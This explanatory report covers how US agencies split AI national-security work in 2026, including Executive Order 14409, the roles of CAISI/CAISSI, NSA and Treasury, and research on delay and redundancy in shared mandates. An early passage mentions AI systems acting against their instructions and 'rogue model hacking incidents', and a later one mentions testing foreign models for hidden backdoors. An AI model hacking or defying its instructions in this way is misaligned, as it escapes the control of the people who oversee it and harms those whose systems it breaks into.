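# Coordination across US agencies on AI and national security: unclear roles, delay and gaps in mandates

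## Which US agencies deal with AI as a national security matter?

About a dozen US departments and agencies, and several White House offices, deal with AI as a national security matter. Their work ranges from testing new models to catching people who misuse them. The United States has no department for AI. Most of these bodies are much older than modern AI and came to it from other work, such as codebreaking, export control or bank security. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the Commerce Department, has worked on AI since it was created.

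Hacking did the most to make AI a national security matter. In April 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, announced Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent convened the heads of the largest banks the same day, according to *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. Officials also worry that a model could help someone with little training make a biological or chemical weapon. A foreign government could gain such abilities by stealing a model, and a rival can gain some of them through distillation, which means training another model on the first one's answers. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the security agencies to guard models against foreign theft and manipulation, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies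 to move faster on AI* (2026). Another concern is AI systems that act against their instructions. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, pointed to "numerous recently disclosed rogue model hacking incidents". The White House now treats this concern as part of the same subject. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that a new task force had commissioned a study of AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability".

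### Statutes and executive orders

With narrow exceptions, a federal agency can force a private company to do something only if an act of Congress gives it that power, called a statutory authority. The president directs how agencies use their authorities, mostly through written instructions called executive orders. An order can set deadlines, name a lead agency or start a program with existing funds without a vote in Congress. But it cannot give an agency new power to compel companies. In 1952, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to head off a wartime strike. The Supreme Court struck down the order because neither a statute nor the Constitution allowed it.

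Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Biden's 2023 order on AI directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results, under the Defense Production Act of 1950. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A statute stays in force until Congress repeals it or it expires.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, governs how the government deals with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Trump signed it on June 2, 2026. Under its closing provisions, agencies keep the legal authority they already had, and the work depends on money from Congress. The order also expressly does not create a mandatory license for new models. NSPM-11, the June memorandum on military and intelligence use of AI, has the same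 legal standing as an executive order. Presidents tend to choose memoranda for security matters, partly because they can keep them secret.

### Lead, coordination, consultation and concurrence

Directives use a few set phrases to divide shared work. A "lead agency" is accountable for a task that several agencies share. It calls the meetings and signs the result, but the role gives it no control over the other agencies' staff or money. "In consultation with" means the lead must ask another agency for its view but can then decide as it likes. "With the concurrence of" means the lead cannot act until the other agency agrees.

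A single sentence of the Atomic Energy Act requires both concurrence and consultation. The secretary of energy may authorize an American company to help produce nuclear material abroad only with the concurrence of the State Department and after consultation with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the departments of Commerce and Defense. The State Department can therefore block the deal, while an objection from Commerce might make the secretary reconsider but would not be binding.

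"In coordination with" is the vaguest of the phrases. It suggests that agencies work out an answer together, which goes further than consulting, but it has no settled legal definition and gives no agency an explicit veto. An agency that must be coordinated with will usually expect to see drafts and to have its objections dealt with, by more senior officials if necessary. Executive Order 14409 relies on consultation and coordination throughout but defines neither, and it has no concurrence clause. For example, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's codebreaking and cybersecurity agency, must consult several other officials before designating a "covered frontier model" (one whose hacking ability passes a set threshold), but the order's wording allows the director to go ahead over their objections.

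### The agencies in December 2026

Horizon mapped the agencies in June 2026, shortly after the two directives, and warned that their roles would change. Since then, the testing unit CAISI, which had looked likely to lose work to NSA, has gained a new name and closer ties to the White House. The voluntary review of new models is run from within the Commerce Department, and *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that companies have used it for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (AP, 2026) reports that in October Trump chose Clayton to lead a task force to coordinate federal AI work. The task force has 120 days from mid-October. Scott Kupor, one of its leaders, told Curi that it might end by dividing AI regulation among different agencies, so the assignments could shift again in early 2027.

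| Body | Work on AI security | Main authority | Can it compel a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (Commerce Department) | Tests models; helps industry write voluntary standards | A commerce secretary's announcement, under the general functions of its parent agency, NIST | No. It asks |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (Commerce Department) | Controls exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment; supported the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Yes. It can require a license and punish breaches |
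| NSA (Department of War) | Designates covered frontier models; helps companies protect models from theft; secures classified and military networks | Presidential directives, including Executive Order 12333 on intelligence and Executive Order 14409 | No, for testing. Developers share models voluntarily |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (Homeland Security) | Defends civilian federal networks; advises 16 critical infrastructure sectors; shares in designing the tests of hacking ability | Homeland Security Act, as Congress amended it in 2018; federal information security law | Rarely. Its binding directives apply to civilian agencies. It has a narrow subpoena power to identify owners of vulnerable systems |
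| Treasury | Helps secure the financial sector; leads a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds; shares in designing the tests | Law on critical infrastructure sectors; Executive Order 14409 | No, on AI testing. Its sanctions are compulsory but serve other purposes |
| Energy Department and national laboratories | Bring nuclear, biological and chemical expertise; run supercomputers that can host models in classified settings | Atomic Energy Act of 1954; NSPM-11 | Mostly no. The act does restrict nuclear weapons data, whoever holds it |
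| Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department since September 2025) | Buys and deploys military AI; sets rules for autonomous weapons; defends its own networks | Statutes on the armed forces and procurement; NSPM-11 | Through contracts. It can also seek to shut out a supplier as a security risk |
| Intelligence community, under the director of national intelligence | Collects and analyzes information on foreign AI | National Security Act of 1947; a 2004 reform act; NSPM-11 | No, as regards testing or releasing a model |
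| FBI (Justice Department) | Investigates computer intrusions, including those that use AI | Federal criminal law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Yes, by subpoena or warrant in a criminal investigation |
| State Department | Works with allies on foreign AI threats and supply chains | Foreign affairs statutes; NSPM-11 | No, on AI in general. It does license arms exports |
| White House offices | Draft directives, review agencies' work and settle disputes | Statutes for several offices; otherwise the president's own authority | No |

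The last row covers several White House offices. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which Congress created in 2021, coordinates cyber policy. The Office of Science and Technology Policy advises on science, the National Security Council brings together the security departments, and the Office of Management and Budget reviews spending. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, runs no agency, yet Horizon described her as a central figure in the response to Mythos. Influence in the White House depends heavily on whom the president listens to, which an organization chart doesn't reliably show.

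Of these bodies, only BIS has a compulsory power over the technology itself that it can use before anyone has committed a crime. That power covers exports, which under US law include the release of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the country. It does not cover approving a model for release to the American public, and the Center for American Progress reasonably objects that the administration is acting there "without any explicit statutory authority from Congress". Still, companies may feel much less free than the legal position in the table's right-hand column suggests, because a request to wait or to hand over a model for testing carries more weight when it comes from a government that also controls export licenses.

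### CAISI's written mandate

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and gave it new instructions, set out in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The unit is to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign systems, including for hidden backdoors, and develops test methods with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office.

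CAISI's remaining work has more to do with trade and industry. It helps companies write voluntary standards and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. By March 2026, a NIST presentation listed the spread of American AI at home and abroad first among the unit's focus areas (NIST, 2026). The same small staff is supposed to find dangers in American models and help sell them. The two aims can be compatible, since buyers want secure products, but they would conflict if an American model did badly in a test.

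By October 2026 the unit had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump started calling AI "super intelligence". Its mandate hardly changed. The current version of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six points, with "SI" in place of "AI". Agreements with developers are still voluntary, and the evaluations the unit leads are still unclassified.

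NIST's testing has gone further in practice than the text describes. In May 2026 NIST (2026) announced agreements with developers that support testing in classified environments, and said that developers frequently supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reported that month that NIST's testing unit had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. A month later, Executive Order 14409 told Treasury, NSA and CISA to design a classified test of hacking ability and gave NIST only the right to be consulted.

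It is now less clear who directs the unit than what it does. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the science office's director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, an Associated Press story published by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials of the unit were informally reporting to a White House office at the administration's request. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), stated that the unit had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. None of this required a change in the law, because the unit's mandate came from a cabinet secretary.

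### Testing, warning and response

Three tasks recur across the agencies: testing models, warning of threats and responding to incidents. Testing involves the most agencies, because no single one has all the expertise. A specialist in software flaws at NSA may know little about biological viruses, and the people who can judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear weapon is accurate mostly work in the Energy Department's laboratories. In 2024, CAISI's predecessor set up a joint testing body, the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), with experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, NSA and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it had participants from more than 10 agencies, according to NIST. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the rules for sharing models with the government before release were still unpublished in October.

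Several agencies gather or pass on warnings. The intelligence agencies follow foreign AI programs, NSA passes technical information to AI companies, CISA advises the operators of power grids and hospitals, and Treasury talks to the banks. NSPM-11 added a partnership between AI companies and security agencies to share threat intelligence and test models jointly, with a deadline of October 2026, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Much of the information has to come from companies. A 2015 law shields them from lawsuits when they share data on cyber threats, but it was due to expire in December 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*.

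The division of labor is clearest in incident response, at least for cyberattacks. Under a 2016 directive from President Obama, the FBI leads the pursuit of the attacker, Homeland Security leads help for the victim, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. CISA carries out Homeland Security's part, so it has the closest working ties with the operators of critical infrastructure. Yet the White House left CISA out of public discussion of the October task force. Experts told Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) that this omission could hamper the task force's work with those operators. Constantin reported in November that the task force had since discussed how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks.

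## Why do unclear roles slow a government down?

Work that several agencies share can stall even when all of them want it done. In a well-known case, the Economic Development Administration, part of the Commerce Department, set out in 1966 to create permanent jobs for minority workers in Oakland, California. It would pay for an aircraft hangar and a terminal, and a private company would lease space, expand and hire. The money was available, local officials were in favor and there was little open conflict. Yet after several years almost nothing had happened, as O’Toole (2011) recounts in *The EDA in Oakland*.

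### Too many required agreements

In *Implementation* (1973), Pressman and Wildavsky attribute the project's failure to causes "of a prosaic and everyday character". They counted 70 separate clearances that the project needed. If each clearance had an independent 80 percent chance of being granted, the chance of getting all 70 would be 0.8^70, or about one in six million. Even at 99 percent each, it would be only 49 percent.

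But many federal programs do work, so something must be wrong with the model. Elinor Bowen argued in 1982 that the chances of getting each clearance are not independent and that officials try again after a refusal. An agency that sees others sign is more likely to sign. Officials can also bundle several clearances into one package, or trim a policy until it passes. If each attempt at a clearance has an 80 percent chance, two attempts at each raise the chance of getting all 70 clearances to about 6 percent, three attempts to 57 percent and four to 89 percent. Bundling the 70 into ten packages, each with an 80 percent chance, gives 11 percent without second attempts. If all 70 offices think so alike that one approval guarantees the rest, the chance is 80 percent.

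Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the model's probabilities and concluded that the model fits only one special case of how governments carry out programs. O'Toole adds that Pressman and Wildavsky fitted their theory to the Oakland story after the fact. So the figure of one in six million should not be read as an estimate. These criticisms still allow a more modest claim, that a long list of clearances will often cause delay where the simple model predicts failure, because persistence can rescue a program but each new attempt takes time.

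### Five agencies and one draft

If five agencies must approve a text one after another, and each takes 10 days on average to reply, approval takes 50 days on average.

If all five get the text at once, the total depends on the slowest reply, and so on how much reply times vary. Suppose they follow an exponential distribution. Most replies then come fairly quickly and a few take very long, and the time an agency has already spent tells the drafter nothing about how much longer it needs. The expected wait for the last reply is

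10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 23 days.

The terms, read from right to left, give the wait for each reply: 2 days for the first, another 2.5, 3.3 and 5 days for the next three, and another 10 days for the last agency's.

If each agency accepts a given draft with probability 0.8, all five accept it 33 percent of the time (0.8 to the fifth power). If any refusal sends a revised draft back to all five, approval takes about three rounds on average (1 divided by 0.33). The expected total rises to 70 days when the agencies read in parallel and 153 days when they read in sequence. Revising as soon as one agency refuses cuts the sequential total to about 103 days.

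Much of this time goes to asking agencies that have already approved the draft to approve it again. If their approvals stand while the drafter settles with each objector separately, each agency needs 12.5 days on average (10 divided by 0.8), and the expected total for all five is only 29 days. This assumes that nobody reopens the deal, but Pressman and Wildavsky write that agreements in Oakland "had to be maintained after they were reached".

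A deadline shortens the process further if silence counts as consent. With a limit of 10 days per round, each agency has a 63 percent chance of replying in time, and later objections don't count. This raises the share of drafts approved in each round from 33 to 51 percent and cuts the expected total time to 19 days. But for 36 percent of the approved texts, at least one agency had an objection that it did not send in time.

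| Rule | Expected total | Approved texts with an unheard objection |
|---|---|---|
| One agency after another; all five reply, then any refusal restarts the round | 153 days | None |
| All at once; any refusal sends the text back to all five | 70 days | None |
| The same, with a 20-day deadline and silence as consent | 44 days | 15% |
| All at once; approvals stand and only objectors read again | 29 days | None |
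| All at once; any refusal sends the text back to all five, with a 10-day deadline and silence as consent | 19 days | 36% |

These figures assume that agencies decide independently, that revising a draft takes no time, that a second draft is no more likely to pass than the first, and that a deadline does not change how fast anybody works. Real drafts usually improve, which would reduce the number of rounds, and a deadline would probably make people work faster. But an agency with a serious objection may need the longest to write it up, in which case the share of unheard objections would be higher than the table shows. An agency that is short of time may also object to everything just to keep the deadline from running out.

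*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) describes a milder deadline that Congress put into pesticide law. Before the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues pesticide rules, it must ask the secretaries of agriculture and health for their views. If they answer in writing within 30 days, the EPA must publish their comments and its own response. Neither department can block the rule, so a department that replies late loses influence but delays the EPA very little.

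### Waiting, rivalry, scattered information and legal doubt

Agencies may work in sequence even after Congress has told them not to. A company that wanted to run a power line across federal land used to need approval from several agencies, and generally applied to them one by one. In 2005 Congress, frustrated by the delays, instructed the Energy Department to coordinate the permits. Nine agencies signed an agreement the next year, with Energy in the lead, but it had little effect, and applicants still went from agency to agency. Nine agencies did not agree on a single review, with a timetable and one shared record, until 2009, after months of negotiation that included a White House office. They also gave the lead on projects on federal land to the Interior and Agriculture departments, which manage most of that land. Freeman and Rossi take the case as evidence that agencies sometimes fail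 to coordinate even on Congress's orders. It also suggests that a lead agency needs some control over the decision itself, which Energy apparently lacked.

Agencies that share a problem may each wait for another to act, even when no formal process requires it. The agency that acts pays for the work and takes the blame if it goes wrong, while one that holds back can blame the others. Freeman and Rossi cite the legal scholar Jason Marisam, who argued that when Congress gives two agencies the same job, the most common result is that one of them leaves it alone. That avoids duplicate work if the other agency does the job, but delays the work if each expects the other to do it.

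When roles are unclear, two agencies may also compete for the same job. Budgets and standing tend to follow responsibilities, so agencies resist losing any. When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, it tried to separate the new department's drug and immigration work from that of older agencies, but the disputes continued. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the arrangements between Homeland Security and the Drug Enforcement Administration could lead both to investigate the same case and could put officers in danger. Investigators also have a reason to share leads late or not at all, because they may lose the case to another agency.

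Even without rivalry, the agency that knows something is often not the one that decides. The Minerals Management Service used to approve offshore drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, while the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) held much of the government's knowledge of the ocean. By the time NOAA raised concerns about environmental harm, the Service had apparently already made its decisions. An agency that receives information late must either reopen its decision, which takes time, or ignore the warning. The EPA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration avoided this problem when they wrote a joint rule on car emissions and fuel economy. After decades of little cooperation, they formed joint technical teams and pooled their data early, and the highway agency revised parts of its cost model in light of EPA research.

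Legal doubt can stop work, because an agency that acts without clear power risks losing in court. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates futures, which are contracts to trade something later at a price fixed now, and the Securities and Exchange Commission regulates securities such as shares. Both claimed jurisdiction over futures on shares. In the early 1980s the two commissions agreed on a ban on futures in single stocks while they worked out who should regulate them, and Congress did not lift it until 2000. Even with full cooperation, their staffs could not have settled the matter permanently, because only Congress or the courts could decide what the statutes allowed.

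### Overlap as insurance

Clearer lines between agencies might reduce these problems, but the political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that reformers who remove overlap may also remove a safety margin. He began with an emergency landing he had been through as a passenger, in which the pilot used other features of the aircraft to make up for a faulty rudder. Landau wrote that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system".

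His central step, which Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) reprints, came from the mathematician John von Neumann. As a designer adds backups, the probability that the whole system fails falls exponentially. If one agency misses 10 percent of dangers, two agencies that look independently will both miss 1 percent, and three will all miss 0.1 percent. Each added agency adds the cost of one agency but cuts the risk tenfold.

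Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, took the argument further and attacked efficiency as a goal for public bodies. An organization with no spare people or parts works well until something breaks, and then a small fault can bring down the whole organization. They gave the example of the carmaker Chrysler, which eliminated its parts inventory to save money. A strike then idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike. Landau and Chisholm recommended adding backups only where a failure would be devastating. A Boeing 747 carried three inertial navigation systems for that reason. They also accepted that there is a limit to how much reliability is worth buying.

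The calculations in favor of overlap assume that each agency's decision is independent of the others', as Pressman and Wildavsky's did. This assumption overstates the difficulty of getting through a chain of clearances, because agencies that think alike tend to approve together. It also overstates the protection that backup agencies provide, because agencies that think alike tend to miss the same things. Engineers found this problem in nuclear plants, where a single cause can disable all the channels of a safety system at once. One calculation put the chance of such a shared failure orders of magnitude above the chance that the channels would all fail from separate causes. Agencies that rely on the same intelligence report, or on figures from the same company, face a similar risk. If 5 percent of dangers leave no trace in the data that all the agencies use, adding agencies cannot bring the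 miss rate below 5 percent.

It helps if the agencies differ. Blanken and Lepore's *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, which is about military planning, separates true duplication from three things that resemble it: extra capacity, hedging across different options, and missions that partly overlap. Most overlap between civilian agencies also isn't exact duplication. For example, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce antitrust law, but Justice can bring criminal cases and the commission mostly seeks orders about future conduct.

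Unlike navigation systems, people in agencies respond to each other. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) presents a game-theoretic model in which a political leader decides how many agencies to put on a task, and each agency then chooses its policy or how hard to work. An agency that expects another to do the job has less reason to do it itself, so in some conditions several agencies achieve less than one would. In the example above, a single agency working properly misses 10 percent of dangers. If each of two agencies works less hard because the other is there, and catches only 60 percent, together they miss 16 percent. The pair does better than the single agency only if each catches more than 68 percent.

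Ting also worked out when overlap is useful. It can help a leader whose agencies do not share the leader's aims, because the leader does not have to rely on a single agency. It helps less if even one agency shares those aims, and it may be unnecessary if the leader can reassign the job when an agency does it badly. The president often lacks that option, because a president cannot simply reassign a task that Congress has given to an agency by statute.

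### Why Congress shares out authority

Much overlap comes from Congress. Freeman and Rossi collected several explanations, each of which probably applies somewhere. Each committee oversees particular agencies, and its members want those agencies to have a part in any new program. Lawmakers may also want the knowledge of more than one agency, or hope that an industry will find two regulators harder to win over than one. Some overlap is accidental, as when the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases, which drew the EPA toward the fuel economy standards that the highway safety agency already ran.

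Shared authority can also result from a political bargain. Freeman and Rossi illustrate this with a model of how the president, the House and the Senate might settle emissions standards for cars. Each wants a different balance between a cleaner environment and the interests of established carmakers. If they gave the job to either the EPA or the highway safety agency alone, the result would fall outside the range that all three prefer to doing nothing. If the two agencies share the job, they have to compromise, and the result may fall inside that range. Lawmakers may prefer that chance to either agency acting alone. Putting one agency in charge later would undo part of the bargain, so such divisions are hard to remove.

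Merging the agencies does not reliably solve the problem either. The Department of Homeland Security combined more than 40 agencies, and Freeman and Rossi call it "highly debatable" whether that made them more effective. A merger can turn a dispute between agencies into a dispute inside one, and it can destroy useful competition. In a reply to them, Biber (2012) treated the choice between combining decisions and splitting them up as one that governments will always face.

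Freeman and Rossi would rather manage shared authority, and they rank the consultation rules that Congress uses by how tightly they bind the deciding agency. The weakest rules only allow an agency to consult others. Stronger ones require it to consult them, or to publish the advice it gets and respond to it. In hydropower licensing, the energy regulator must follow other agencies' recommendations unless it finds that they conflict with the law and publishes its reasons. The strongest rules require another agency's concurrence. The Interior Department, for instance, needs the EPA's agreement before it issues rules on coal mining waste.

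A duty to consult can be stronger than its name suggests. The Endangered Species Act requires only that agencies consult the federal wildlife agencies about projects that may harm protected species. In practice, the wildlife agencies' advice can work as a veto, because an agency that ignores it risks penalties and defeat in court.

Agencies can also sign a memorandum of understanding, which is quick to write and easy to change, but courts generally can't enforce it, and agencies may stop following it without formally ending it. A joint rule takes longer and binds both agencies until they formally change it, which suits standards that an industry must plan around. Freeman and Rossi add that none of these tools does much if the agencies are in serious conflict, and that somebody above them then has to step in. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warned that writing coordination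 into statutes may blur who is responsible for a decision and weaken the president's control over the agencies involved.

### When overlap costs time and when it prevents a miss

Agencies can overlap without coordinating much, or coordinate without overlapping, and Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, warned against confusing the two. Whether an extra agency slows the work depends mostly on whether the others must wait for its approval. When every agency has to approve, each addition lengthens the expected wait, as with the five agencies and their draft. But an extra agency that can raise the alarm by itself adds another chance to catch a fault. In a hypothetical example from Freeman and Rossi, an offshore rig's regulator has been lax about safety standards, but a Coast Guard inspector may still find the violation without waiting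 for the regulator.

Extra reviewers also raise more false alarms. If five agencies each independently object to 5 percent of sound proposals, at least one will object to about 23 percent of them. This does little harm if an objection only leads to a second look, but a lot if it halts the work. Overlap can also burden outsiders. Xiong, Wang and colleagues, in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, linked overlapping agencies in China to higher compliance costs for contractors in public-private partnerships.

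A veto is still worth the delay where a mistake would be grave and hard to reverse and waiting does little harm. The State Department's veto over nuclear cooperation abroad is one example. In an emergency, waiting is dangerous, so it makes more sense to let one agency act while the others watch and object. Doran (2011), in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, draws a related distinction with respect to Congress, in a proposal that would encourage overlap in designing programs and discourage it in carrying them out. Testing AI models, which agencies argued over in 2026, involves both kinds of work. Several agencies can look for different faults at the same time, but they can also delay each other if all of them must agree on the test before any can start.

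## Who tests frontier AI models, and how long did it take to decide?

By May 2026 two federal bodies were testing frontier models, but the White House had not decided which should lead. CAISI tested models under agreements with developers, and NSA had access to Mythos, the Anthropic model that had alarmed officials in April. On June 2, four weeks after CAISI and the White House cyber office had released separate plans, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409. It put Treasury, NSA and CISA in charge of measuring the models' hacking ability and gave the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, a consulting role. In practice, however, the commerce secretary was sharing the lead with the treasury secretary and the national cyber director by August.

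### April and May: competing plans

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general release. CAISI had two directors that month. The first, Collin Burns, lasted only days (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). Burns had worked at Anthropic, and unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of his appointment. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over at the end of April.

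On Tuesday, May 5, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The same day, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that ONCD, the White House cyber office, was drafting a framework that would require the Pentagon to test models for safety before federal, state or local governments used them. The plans could have coexisted, because CAISI would test models before public release and the Pentagon would test them before government use. But they came from different offices, and a White House official would say only that any policy announcement "will come directly from the president".

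Over the next few days the administration seemed unsure whether it wanted a testing scheme. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that officials were studying an order that would let companies release risky models only "after they've been proven safe", which he compared to the approval of a new drug. By Thursday the administration was distancing itself from tighter regulation (Uren, 2026, *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*). On Friday, three days after announcing the new agreements, CAISI took down the web page about them. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported that CAISI's staff were given no reason for the instruction. The Washington Post attributed the removal to "sensitivity" from the White House.

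On May 11, Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in the Post (*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*) that Commerce officials and national security aides were sharply split over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger part in evaluating models. One person called the dispute a "knife fight". The plan came from the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who wanted an evaluation center in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. In the space of a week, press reports said his office had proposed putting testing first in the Pentagon and then under the intelligence director. Pro-industry aides argued that any regulation would slow American companies.

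### The case for NSA and the case for CAISI

The main argument for NSA is its expertise. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said on May 12 that it would be "insane" for the agency not to have the most capable hacking tools, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*. NSA was already testing Mythos by then. An evaluator that knows how foreign hackers work can probably judge a model's hacking ability better than one that relies on public information. NSA can also keep the results secret, which matters if they would show attackers what a model can do.

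But Himes was mostly arguing that NSA needs the models for its own work. That is a good reason to give NSA early access, but a weaker reason to put it in charge of testing. An agency that wants to use a model's discoveries may be reluctant to disclose them.

Commerce officials warned that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would see the testing as a weapon, according to The Next Web. CAISI already had the agreements, and its relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic dated from the Biden administration. It also covers more than hacking. Uren pointed out that AI companies worry about models helping with biological and chemical weapons too, which is outside NSA's field. CAISI's successor, CAISSI, continued that work. In October, the AI company Scale published DualChem, a test of AI models' chemistry risks that it developed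 in partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

CAISI's main weakness is its size. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, also judged it underfunded. Its leadership has also been unstable. Stanciuc (2026) reported on July 21, in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, that Fall had resigned as director after about three months. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

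So far there is no public sign that companies have withdrawn, as Commerce officials predicted they would. By late August NSA had a key role in the voluntary program and wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since used the review for top models. Their participation is weak evidence that they trust NSA, because they had already seen from the June 12 export controls that the government could force a model off the market.

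Few outsiders wanted to exclude either agency. Himes said Commerce should also have a role. Uren thought the intelligence agencies should contribute their expertise but not control the whole process, because AI affects too much outside their field. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, later asked the White House to let the two work together. That left the harder questions of which agency would make the final decision and how much the public would learn.

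### The canceled signing and the signed order

Trump called off the signing of an order on AI security hours before the May 21 ceremony, to which the White House had invited AI executives. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the cancellation followed an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump publicly explained that he did not want a "blocker" on the American lead over China. He signed a revised version in private 12 days later.

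The signed order differs little from the draft. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, compared them and found two notable differences. The draft let the government have a covered frontier model for up to 90 days before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. The signed order cut this to 30 days, though some in the industry had pushed for 14. The signed order also replaced the director of NIST, one of the officials to be consulted, with the commerce secretary, acting through that director. This gave the secretary, Howard Lutnick, a personal role in the process but gave his department no more power.

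The Next Web described a quite different draft, which would have given CAISI a formal mandate and required developers to file reports. BGR and Lennett are more reliable on this point because both compared the wording of the two versions. Neither mentions such provisions, and Lennett calls the versions nearly identical. More than one draft may have been circulating.

Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, said Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war" because Trump still signed practically the same document.

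### Who does what under Executive Order 14409

The text that the White House issued on June 2 divides the work as follows.

| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National cyber director, NSA, CISA |
| Classified test of hacking ability | Treasury, NSA and CISA jointly | National cyber director (for the chief of staff), president's science adviser, Commerce through NIST |
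| Decision on what counts as a covered frontier model | NSA director | National cyber director, science adviser, CISA director, others in the Department of War |
| Voluntary framework for developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA jointly | Same as for the classified test |

None of the three joint leads ranks above the others, and the order has no procedure for settling disagreements among them. They build the test together, but the NSA director alone sets the threshold. The order does not require the director to consult Treasury about the threshold, although Treasury is a joint lead on the test, or Commerce, although developers were already handing over models under its agreements.

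One sentence in the order directs the three leads to "determine the threshold" for a covered frontier model, then gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. It is unclear whether the director sets the threshold, decides that a particular model exceeds it, or both. BGR reads the sentence as giving the director the final say. Budd also read the order as letting the director decide when to share results with developers, though the text seems to leave that to all three leads.

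The order is even vaguer about whom developers should deal with. A company may ask "the Federal Government" whether its model is covered, give it access to the model, and work with it to choose trusted partners, but no provision names an office to contact. CAISI would have been a natural choice because it already had staff and agreements for this work. Some officials thought the order assigned a new group to work CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal called the order a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and for Cairncross.

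Within about two weeks, Cairncross and Bessent were at odds. Cairncross believed Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not shown enough urgency, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). A White House spokeswoman said they were working closely together. Each can cite the order's text in support. Treasury comes first among the three leads, but Cairncross must be consulted on every major task and speaks for the president's chief of staff.

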